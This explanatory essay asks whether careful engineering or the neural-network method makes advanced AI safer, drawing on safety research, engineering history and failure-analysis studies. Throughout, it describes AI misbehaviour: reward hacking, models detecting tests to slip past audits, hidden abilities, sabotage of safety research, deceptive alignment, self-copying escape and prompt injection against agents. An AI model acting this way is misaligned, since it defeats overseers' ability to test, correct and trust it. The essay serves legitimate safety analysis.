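# Engineering practice in AI development and the risks of advanced systems

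## What does it mean for an AI system to be well engineered or improvised?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do tasks that people usually need intelligence for, such as writing, planning and programming. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable ones with large staffs and budgets. Start-ups, university groups and hobbyists build many others, often by combining parts that others made. Some of these systems may become powerful enough to do serious harm, so researchers and forecasters ask whether the way people build a system affects how dangerous it is.

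This question involves two comparisons. The first is between methods. For example, is a system safer because it is a large neural network that learned from data rather than a collection of hand-written rules? The second is between careful and careless work with the same method. Evidence on one comparison settles little about the other, but they are easy to confuse because the same few companies have the dominant method, the most money and the largest testing teams.

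### How a developer makes a frontier model

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the time. In 2026 the leading ones all use the mainstream method: they train a large neural network on a large dataset, then improve it by reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them (the "weights") each time the network makes an error. Nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with guidance from over 100 experts, adds that even the developers often cannot explain a model's behaviour or show that a given failure will not occur. A fault introduced early in development can therefore go unnoticed until late.

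Developers begin by gathering text, images and code from across the internet. They remove duplicates and filter out material they do not want, which may include dangerous technical knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September 2026, lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, meaning material that other models had generated. A hurried team can filter too little, lose track of where its data came from, or let test questions slip into the training set, which makes high scores on those tests weak evidence of the model's ability.

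In pretraining, the network processes this material for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet shaped for any particular use. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a flaw found after the run is expensive to undo.

Many developers now add a stage called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) names four recent coding models whose makers trained them on hundreds of billions of extra tokens (words or pieces of words) at this stage. The material includes whole code repositories, change histories and build logs, much of it too long for ordinary pretraining. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), midtraining is meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning by instilling habits such as checking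 an answer and backtracking from a dead end. The guide's evidence is an experiment called OctoThinker, in which the same reinforcement learning recipe produced strong gains on Qwen models but failed entirely on Llama models, whose earlier training had lacked material dense in reasoning. A team that copies only the reinforcement learning step from another team may therefore get a very different result.

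Post-training turns the base model into something useful. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on a chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards the better attempts. The score may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The design of the score matters a lot because a model can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Careful developers inspect their training tasks for such flaws but still miss some. Anthropic, for example, missed that a few of Fable 5.1's practice environments rewarded guessing login details.

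Developers test a model throughout training and up to release. They measure what it can do, including dangerous things such as helping with a biological weapon, and how it tends to behave. For its September model, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts just to assess behaviour, and experts read hundreds by hand. Developers in a hurry may run fewer tests, use no outside testers, or let managers set a launch date before the results arrive. Careful testing also has limits. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests before release poorly predict how a model behaves in use, and they report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Researchers are also developing the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

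Developers can choose how widely to release a model. They can publish the weights for anyone to download, sell access through their own servers, admit only chosen customers, or keep the model in-house. They cannot recall weights once they are public. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for general release, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. In September the company released one model under two names: Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards for vetted users. After release, careful developers watch how the system behaves and correct the problems they find.

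A model by itself only turns inputs into outputs. To let it act, programmers surround it with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives it memory and tools, for instance for browsing the web or running commands on a computer. The model and scaffold together are called an agent. Anyone can write a scaffold, even if they had no part in training the model. A hastily written one may give the agent more permissions than its job needs, or pass it web pages without checking for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in outside content so that the agent follows them.

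### Four properties that vary separately

"Mainstream against improvised" combines differences in method, process quality, resources and the software that someone adds afterwards, although it sounds like a single scale from large, careful developers to small, reckless ones.

Method is the technical approach, and using it does not require wealth. A hobbyist who downloads a model and fine-tunes it at home uses the same method as the company that trained it. Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, has made this cheap. Bengio and colleagues mention researchers who distilled a model with as few as 1,000 examples.

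Process quality is how carefully people design, train, test, review and release a system. An improvised system is one built without systematic design, testing or review. The term applies regardless of method or builder, so a frontier developer in a rush can produce an improvised system, while a small university group writing rules by hand can avoid doing so. Process quality is hard to see from outside. The public knows little about how companies build, safeguard and test their most advanced models, especially those kept in-house, and has to judge largely by what the companies publish.

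Resources are money, staff, chips and data. A company can use them to take more care, such as by hiring outside testers or doing a second training run, or it can use them to move faster. The added software includes the scaffold, its permissions and any filters on the model's inputs or outputs. It is often written by people who have never met the model's developers.

OpenClaw, an open-source agent, shows how far these properties can diverge. The programmer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a personal project. It runs on the user's own computer, takes requests through messaging apps and calls on an outside model, which may be a frontier model such as Claude or GPT. A frontier model is built with all the resources of its developer and whatever care that developer took. The scaffold, by contrast, had accumulated 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors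 in less than three months, as noted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported, Steinberger said he was acting as his own legal and security team during this time.

Weak engineering matters more in such software than in an ordinary app because text from the model can make the computer run a command or overwrite a file. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, for the project. The total is partly due to OpenClaw's fame, which attracted an unusual number of security researchers. The project's lack of a mature process for handling reports of flaws during the weeks when its popularity surged is stronger evidence of weak engineering. A foundation has since taken over the project.

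*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the model and the scaffold each contribute to an agent's risk. It ran 205 test attacks on OpenClaw and five commercial variants, with several different models inside. Changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed changed the risk markedly. The agents as a group were also considerably riskier than the models on their own. With the same Kimi model inside, the variant from Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi, let test attacks spread to other machines more often than the original OpenClaw did, which suggests that commercial resources don't guarantee careful engineering. Each of the 13 attack categories contains only about sixteen attacks, so the direction of such a difference is more reliable than its size.

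### Neats and scruffies

AI researchers had a similar dispute from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s. Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to understand language, named the two camps. The "neats", including John McCarthy, wanted to build intelligence on one formal system, typically logic, and to verify their programs mathematically. The "scruffies", including Schank, used whatever mixture of techniques worked and judged a program by running it. According to the blog Grand Text Auto (2008), Schank, Robert Abelson and their collaborators wrote programs in this spirit that rephrased newspaper reports, made up stories, translated between languages and modelled ideological reasoning. These tasks are all hard to state as axioms. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990), Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology refused to pick a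 side, arguing that there is no one best way to represent knowledge or solve problems, and that every formally neat component needs some scruffier machinery to connect it with a goal. He treated neural network enthusiasts as another camp, whose ideology was to build in as little structure as possible and rely on learning for the rest.

Neither "well engineered" nor "improvised" describes today's neural networks well. A single training procedure with an exact mathematical statement adjusts every weight in the network, but developers use trial and error to decide which data to mix and how large each adjustment should be. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* reports ablations on these choices, which are experiments that vary one ingredient to see what it contributes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a widely used AI textbook, spoke in 2003 of "the victory of the neats",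 the researchers who favored mathematically rigorous methods, but had changed their minds by 2021. The shift matters for safety because the neats could hope to prove that a program met its specification, while even a careful frontier developer has to rely mostly on tests, which don't provide that assurance.

### Accident, misalignment and misuse

An accident happens when a system fails at something both its developers and its users wanted it to do, as when an agent passes a user's private photograph to an outside service. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, for example to commit fraud or break into a network. Bengio and colleagues add "systemic" risks, such as lost jobs, but these arise from the widespread use of AI and depend less on how developers built any particular system.

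Reliability, or doing a task consistently, is different from alignment, or having the intended aims. Bengio and colleagues define "reliability" more broadly, as the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, so by their definition a misaligned system is unreliable. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two failures look so different to a tester. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and travelled competently to the old spot, so it had become reliable at something nobody wanted. In another experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was right, but no better at getting answers right.

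Ordinary quality control is good at finding inconsistent systems, because they fail some of the time when tested repeatedly. But the coin-collecting agent would have passed any number of tests with the coin in its usual place. Reliability also doesn't protect against misuse, since a dependable tool works as reliably for a criminal as for anyone else.

The gravest outcome under discussion is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely difficult. Some experts think this could end in human extinction, while others find such outcomes implausible. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires a system that has the necessary capabilities, has a propensity to use them harmfully, and is deployed where it has the opportunity to do so. Method and resources largely determine the system's capabilities, and training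 shapes its propensities. The opportunity comes largely from the release decision and the scaffold, so someone who could never train a frontier model might still provide it.

### The two questions a forecaster must answer

Making a numerical estimate of the risk of catastrophe, as some forecasters have done, requires knowing how likely each kind of project is to be the first to build AI advanced enough to cause one, and how dangerous that kind would be if it were first. The overall risk is each kind's chance of being first multiplied by the danger if it is, added up over all the kinds. A reckless kind of project that is almost never first therefore adds little to the total, while a careful kind that is nearly always first may account for most of it, even if each such project is fairly safe.

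Several forces affect who arrives first. Research momentum is the tendency of a method that already has people, money, tools and hardware to attract more of them. It can end in lock-in, where a method stays dominant because switching has become too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Among developers using the same method, the main factors are the lead, which is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, and the hope of a first-mover advantage, which is a lasting benefit from reaching a capability or a market before rivals.

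The two answers also affect each other. A developer that fears losing its lead may test less, and a project that was careful when the forecaster assessed it may be less careful by the time it wins. Even after that, a later developer with a distilled copy of the system, or a stranger with a downloaded one, can still cause an accident or misuse the system, and may have none of the first developer's safeguards.

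## Why might careful engineering make an advanced system safer?

A developer who trains a neural network carefully will almost certainly release a system with fewer ordinary faults, such as leaking passwords or deleting the wrong files, than one who trains the same kind of network in a hurry. It is harder to say whether care also lowers the chance of a catastrophe. People who think it does point to engineers' habits, the cost of selling unsafe products, large companies' testing budgets, and older technologies that became safe through repeated repairs.

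### The argument from engineering culture

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that engineers develop AI step by step, as they do any other technology. They design it to meet several requirements at once, test it before use and keep adjusting it. He thinks a disaster would require designers who were brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. As evidence, he cites death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents, which have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers studied the statistics and changed rules and designs. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on the blog Why Evolution Is True, he adds that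 nobody would build a machine with the single goal of making paperclips, because engineers never design a complex technology to do one thing regardless of the consequences. He gives the example of his food processor, which has a safety guard.

The accident record is good evidence that societies can make a technology safer after it has started killing people. It is weaker evidence about a technology's first years, since the rates fell from peaks that earlier machines had caused. The paperclip reply also assumes that designers choose a machine's goals. Developers of a neural network choose what to reward, but the network may learn a different aim, as the coin-collecting agent did. Pinker answers that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant. But in response to fears of a power-hungry AI, he also argues that being smart is different from wanting something. By that reasoning,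 a system could understand its developers' wishes and have no motive to follow them.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, compares AI with jet aircraft. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he says that fearing a superintelligence that someone simply switches on is like imagining that engineers would put a thousand passengers on the first transatlantic jet without ever testing it. He says airliners became very safe through decades of fine-tuning, though TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers died during this trial and error. In slides reproduced in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he compares worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI today with worrying about turbojet safety in 1920, and accepts that small mistakes along the way may hurt some people.

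LeCun's confidence, however, rests partly on replacing today's mainstream method, large language models. He regards them as an "off-ramp" from the road to human-level intelligence, and wants systems with hard-wired objectives that prevent any output from breaking their guardrails. His confidence therefore offers little reassurance about a language model, no matter how carefully its developers work.

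In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect market forces to be the main reason AI stays under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They want regulation to fill the gaps. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety contributed to Cruise's and Uber's failures.

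A few companies can't establish a general rule, and self-driving cars are unusual because when one hits someone, everyone can see whose car it was, and a regulator can take away the company's licence. Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, where companies neglected safety to compete until regulation made them bear the cost of their accidents.

The fear of losing money is even less effective at preventing a catastrophe, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a very powerful company might do enormous damage before it went out of business, and that even an obscure company's agent might escape and copy itself. They would rely less on alignment than on keeping AI systems from gaining dangerous power, for instance by granting each system only the permissions it needs and adding circuit breakers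 that halt it when it crosses a safety threshold. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that such control is enough without alignment.

### Catching misalignment and retraining

Sam Bowman, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, applies repeated repair to misalignment. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), he compares a developer to a beginner at bowling, whose aim is poor but whose ball still reaches the pins because bumpers block the gutters. The plan is for early systems about as capable as human experts. A developer fine-tunes a base model and audits it at several points using many methods, such as examining the network's internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If staff find a sign of misalignment, they search the training logs and data for the cause, return to an earlier version of the model, change the training and try again.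 They keep monitoring after release and repeat the process if they find a warning sign. Anthropic had already done this on a small scale with Claude 3.7. It found reward hacking on programming tasks when it tested partly trained versions of the model, and changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Bowman doesn't trust any single audit, but thinks half a dozen well-resourced ones would catch any dangerous misalignment in such a system. If each of six audits misses 30% of dangerous models, and the misses are independent, all six will miss only about one dangerous model in 1,400 (0.3⁶). But if a model can tell when people are testing it, several audits may fail together, and the combined miss rate could be close to that of the best single audit. Resources matter most for this kind of repeated auditing, since few small teams could afford six separate, well-staffed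 audit programmes.

Bowman warns that each pass through the loop also selects for misaligned models that the audits can't catch. Suppose the audits approve every safe model and miss 5% of misaligned ones. If a fifth of training attempts produce a misaligned model, then out of 1,000 attempts, 800 safe models and 10 misaligned ones pass, so about 1% of the approved models are misaligned. If nine tenths of attempts produce a misaligned model, 100 safe models and 45 misaligned ones pass, and the share rises to about 31%. A developer whose first ten attempts all failed should suspect that it is closer to the second case. The real risk may be even higher, because staff who adjust the training until a warning disappears may not have fixed the problem behind it. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent and varied audits could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times, whereas one with two or three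 audits might be in trouble after a handful.

He expects the approach to weaken once AI systems are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety. His evidence that it works until then is that thorough testing might have caught essentially every case of naturally occurring misalignment researchers had seen. But those cases would not include a misaligned model that evaded every test.

### What made flying safe

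Commercial aviation is a good example of a dangerous technology that engineers made safe. According to Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100.

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how engineers learned from accidents. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers could not establish the cause, so they made dozens of changes that might address it, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked from fatigue. Engineers could now base repairs on a known cause instead of guesses, and other manufacturers could design against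 fatigue too.

Aircraft engineers could learn from failures because they could see them, the industry survived them, and later aircraft were similar enough for the lessons to apply. AI only sometimes meets these conditions.

Some AI failures are as obvious as the crash of a Comet airliner, for instance when an agent deletes a customer's files. Bowman worries mainly about models that quietly sabotage safety research or hide dangerous abilities. A developer would see reassuring results despite those failures.

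A plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, and the authorities can ground every other aircraft of the same type. A developer can't withdraw every copy of an AI model whose weights are public. If people lost control of an advanced system, they might never get to apply what they had learned from the failure.

It is less clear whether later failures will resemble earlier ones. A Windows on Theory essay gives two reasons why AI is harder to make safe than aircraft. AI may go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in a decade, and a general-purpose system has no single outcome to track, such as a safe landing. But the essay also predicts that the most advanced systems will largely be scaled-up versions of current ones, so developers can test safety techniques on today's models. That seems right for many faults. For example, a lesson about an agent with too many permissions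 should apply to its successors. But testing models that can't seize control doesn't directly show what a model would do if it could. Learning from repeated failures is therefore a strong reason to expect fewer small, frequent accidents, but a weak reason to expect that developers will avoid loss of control.

### Challenger and the warnings that became routine

Visible failures don't help if people get used to them. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets in cold weather. Engineers had been finding damaged O-rings on returned boosters since 1981.

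In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, dealt with this damage. They analysed it, concluded that the joint still had enough margin and classed the risk as acceptable. Each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold weather, but they could not prove the danger. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed the rules, which suggests that a culture of tests and reviews may not be enough to prevent such accidents.

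AI developers could repeat this pattern. If a developer finds reward hacking in one model after another, reduces it each time and sees no serious harm, its staff may come to treat some reward hacking as normal, although the same tendency could do far more damage in a more capable model. Bowman argues that alignment looks tractable partly because frontier models had been widely used without anyone discovering a deep divergence from their developers' intentions. That was evidence about those models, but it may not apply to more capable ones, just as the earlier shuttle flights were evidence about O-rings only in warmer weather. Developers can partly protect themselves by deciding, before anyone sees the test results, which results would stop a launch.

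### Accidents in well-run organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. He developed the idea after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators didn't foresee and may not understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in. When a system has both properties, small faults will occasionally combine into a major accident. Extra safety devices may not prevent this, because they add parts that can interact. Perrow recommended giving up technologies for which such an accident would be catastrophic and alternatives exist.

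A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, responded by studying organisations that seemed to defy this prediction: US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and an electricity company with a nuclear plant. These "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, kept backups for people as well as equipment, and encouraged staff to report their own mistakes. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could halt flight operations, and in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan later compared both theories with the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of alarming near-accidents in a programme with a reputation for excellent safety, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

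The dispute is hard to settle because a long run without a disaster could come from either good management or luck. The Berkeley findings also transfer poorly to frontier AI, because a carrier crew repeats much the same operations thousands of times with equipment that experts understand well, while AI developers replace their models every few months and can't fully explain how any of them work.

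But Perrow's theory also implies that careful engineers can make a system safer by loosening its coupling. Agents that act at machine speed and pass work to one another are tightly coupled. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow measures from system safety and software design that are well suited to loosening this coupling, such as reversible actions and automatic shutdowns. These give people time to intervene even when nobody foresaw the fault, but they offer less protection against a capable system that is trying to get around them.

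### Making the argument for safety explicit

Regulators in several industries ask companies for a safety case, which goes beyond a list of tests to explain why the evidence shows that a system is safe enough. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from car-making to healthcare have since adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

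Engineers define the system and where people will use it, list its hazards (potential sources of harm), and estimate how likely and how severe the harm from each would be. They eliminate the hazards they can and reduce the others. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In Britain the usual standard is that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

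Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, with a main goal at the top, smaller goals beneath it and evidence at the bottom. Feakins and colleagues draw one for a frontier model with two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A simplified branch for biological weapons might look like this:

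| Part of the argument | Example |
|---|---|
| Main goal | The system does not lead to a catastrophe when the public uses it through the developer's servers |
| Hazardous event | The system gives someone effective help with a biological weapon |
| Strategy | Show that the developer has controlled this event during development, at release and afterwards |
| Goal for development | The model has little of the necessary knowledge and refuses to share what it has |
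| Evidence | Records of data filtering; refusal rates before and after safety training |
| Goal for release | Determined users can't get around the refusals |
| Evidence | Results from outside experts who tried to |
| Goal after release | Staff notice and stop attempts that get through |
| Evidence | Monitoring logs; results of drills |
| Remaining risk | Some harmful answers will still get through, and a named executive accepts this |

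The diagram makes weak points easier to find. For example, a critic might accept that the experts failed to get around the refusals but ask whether they had as much time as a real attacker would.

Safety cases for frontier AI have become popular with developers and governments since 2024, but Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think most of them don't serve their purpose. Their main objection is that AI researchers usually write the case after the model is finished and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers base their argument on the design decisions they made throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, and use test results as only part of the support. Feakins and colleagues also cite a published safety case that claims a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and lists evidence, but doesn't explain how the evidence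 supports the claim. A case like that can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

The criticism extends beyond safety cases. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it. They report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

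AI developers could fix some of this quickly by keeping a log of hazards, recording why they made each training decision and naming who accepts the remaining risk. They may not yet be able to meet the larger demand, which is to argue from a system's design that it is safe. An aerospace engineer can explain why a thicker panel resists fatigue. Bowman expects that AI developers will not understand alignment as well in time and will have to depend on trial and error, which he calls "humbling and disconcerting". A developer could document every training decision and still be unable to show that those decisions prevent deceptive alignment.

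### When AI writes the code

The case for careful engineering assumes that competent people examine what they build, and this is becoming less true. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic also estimated that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of its research and development work. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises and approves the result without necessarily understanding it. Researchers have long worried that AI will produce work too advanced for people to check. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of output may overwhelm reviewers well before then.

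The most detailed evidence comes from an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) they merged. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Total volume tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

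Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures are coarse and miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. They also capture only faults that someone noticed. That may be good enough for a business application, since most serious faults show up eventually. But a subtle error in the code that trains or tests a frontier model could affect the finished model without anyone tracing the effect back to the error.

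AI assistance can also narrow people's thinking about safety. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes what may happen when an engineer starts from an AI-written list of hazards for a robot that cares for elderly people at home. The list might cover collisions and mechanical faults but omit the ways a person with dementia could misread the robot's warnings. The engineer then spends 60 to 70% of the available time, by Siddique's estimate, checking the listed items and doubts any hazard the AI left out. Managers also allow less time for the work because they have seen the AI finish in minutes. These effects multiply, so three that each left an engineer with 80% of the ability to find further hazards would together leave 51%.

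This model is theoretical, and Siddique has not measured the combined effect in a real safety team. Siddique does cite some experimental support, a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Newer AI models would write better lists, though a better list might also make engineers less inclined to look beyond it. Siddique proposes changing the order of work. Engineers can write their own analysis first and then ask the AI what they missed, or people and AI can work separately and merge their results. In the model, the same AI tool can improve or worsen the analysis depending on the order of work.

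Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether developers understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research or code and ask the people responsible for it to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the developer would stop work on that piece, and hold any release that depended on it, until they could. If a fraction p of a developer's projects would fail, then n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding one takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in twenty would. The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, and could easily miss a single dangerous project.

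They would also deliberately leave a large gap. Contributors would need to thoroughly understand their software and how they ran their experiments, but auditors would not expect them to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour, because nobody in the industry can yet do that reliably.

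## Is the mainstream method itself safer or more dangerous than its alternatives?

Training a large neural network leaves developers unable to explain why the model behaves as it does, and more careful work would not change that. Judging the method itself means asking whether a team that used a neural network would be more likely to cause serious harm than an equally careful team that built advanced AI another way.

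### Early warnings about poorly understood designs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work full time on the dangers of advanced AI, was suspicious of neural networks long before they became the mainstream method. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), he objected to techniques that work without their users knowing why. He named neural networks, whose reasons for a decision nobody can see, and evolutionary programming, in which a computer makes random changes to programs and keeps the ones that score best. These programs usually do what people asked in tested situations, but may also do something else. He wanted an AI that could rewrite itself many times while keeping exactly the same goal, and he thought these techniques were unsuited to building one. His nightmare was that the field would perfect powerful, public techniques that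 were good enough to build dangerous AI but useless for building safe AI.

Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with a story about army researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs it had not seen, but the army found it useless. The photographers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He warned that the story might be apocryphal, but researchers have since documented similar mistakes. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a network that told woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Adding noodles to a corner of the picture fooled it 45% of the time.

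In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI designed from scratch with whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's brain, and with "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows some of the brain's workings. He considered neuromorphic AI the least safe, because its builders could succeed by imitating things they only partly understood, and the result might lack the compassion that a copy of a whole person could keep. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of his argument, emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition to machine intelligence, but its overall effect is unclear if a second transition, from emulations to AI, follows. Bostrom also worried that very powerful hardware would let people succeed by brute force with less insight.

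Large neural networks fit these warnings closely. Their units loosely imitate brain cells, and developers make them more capable largely by adding data and computing power. One procedure trains the whole network, so they are not a patchwork in the scruffies' sense, but they are poorly understood. Colin Allen notes in a commentary on Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* that Yudkowsky dismissed as wishful thinking the early belief that neural networks would be intelligent. The networks' later success counts against that judgement but makes his complaint about their opacity more urgent.

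A design that people fully understand can still be dangerous. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent, AIXI, in a single equation. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives a program of *n* bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ so that simpler explanations count for more, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward across all of them. Nobody can run AIXI, because it needs unlimited computing power. But the equation shows that a powerful agent that only maximises reward has a reason to seize control of whatever supplies the reward. People who understand a design can see such a danger before they build anything, which is much less likely with a neural network.

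### Grown rather than designed

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow a modern AI instead of designing it. As with the coin-collecting agent, training gives the intended aim the same score as any other aim that leads to the same behaviour in every training situation. Careful developers can rule out more of the wrong aims by adding more varied situations, but they can't safely include one in which the system really could overpower them.

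Their main analogy is with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet it produced people who enjoy sweet food and sex, and who later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. The analogy shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce creatures that want another. It is a weaker guide to how large that gap will be in AI, because evolution had no foresight, while developers can choose the training data, inspect the result and start again.

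In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reject "this entire AI paradigm", though they don't want to return to the hand-written rules of the 1950s to 1990s. They see no reason in principle why people couldn't build a safe superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything, with enough understanding of it and different formal tools. They also reject the argument that researchers need stronger models to study alignment. Nobody could work out exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, threatened its users, and Yudkowsky and Soares think existing models contain enough such puzzles to occupy researchers for decades.

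In *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance* (2025), the AI company Conjecture argues that neural networks are worse than a notoriously bad piece of ordinary software, an Oracle database. A former Oracle employee described the database as millions of lines of tangled code, in which programmers had to run millions of tests after every small change. Oracle's programmers could at least test small parts of the code separately, while AI developers don't know how to divide a network into parts they can test. Ordinary software that nobody understands also eventually becomes too hard to improve, which warns its programmers that they no longer understand it. AI developers lose that warning because a neural network can keep improving as they add data and computing power. Conjecture has an interest in this conclusion because it is developing an alternative, "cognitive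 software", which would treat AI tasks as programs that engineers write, test and maintain.

Neural networks may not always be so poorly understood. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* points out that people used steam engines long before they knew why they worked, and that studying them led to thermodynamics. But engineers could learn from exploding boilers, as they did from crashing aircraft, because the damage was limited.

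### Designs that repairs might not fix

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *On unfixably unsafe AGI architectures* (2020) that fixing misaligned aims one accident at a time might fail even if developers have plenty of warning. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. He calls a design unfixable if making it safe would mean going back and developing a very different kind of AI, or if no safer kind exists.

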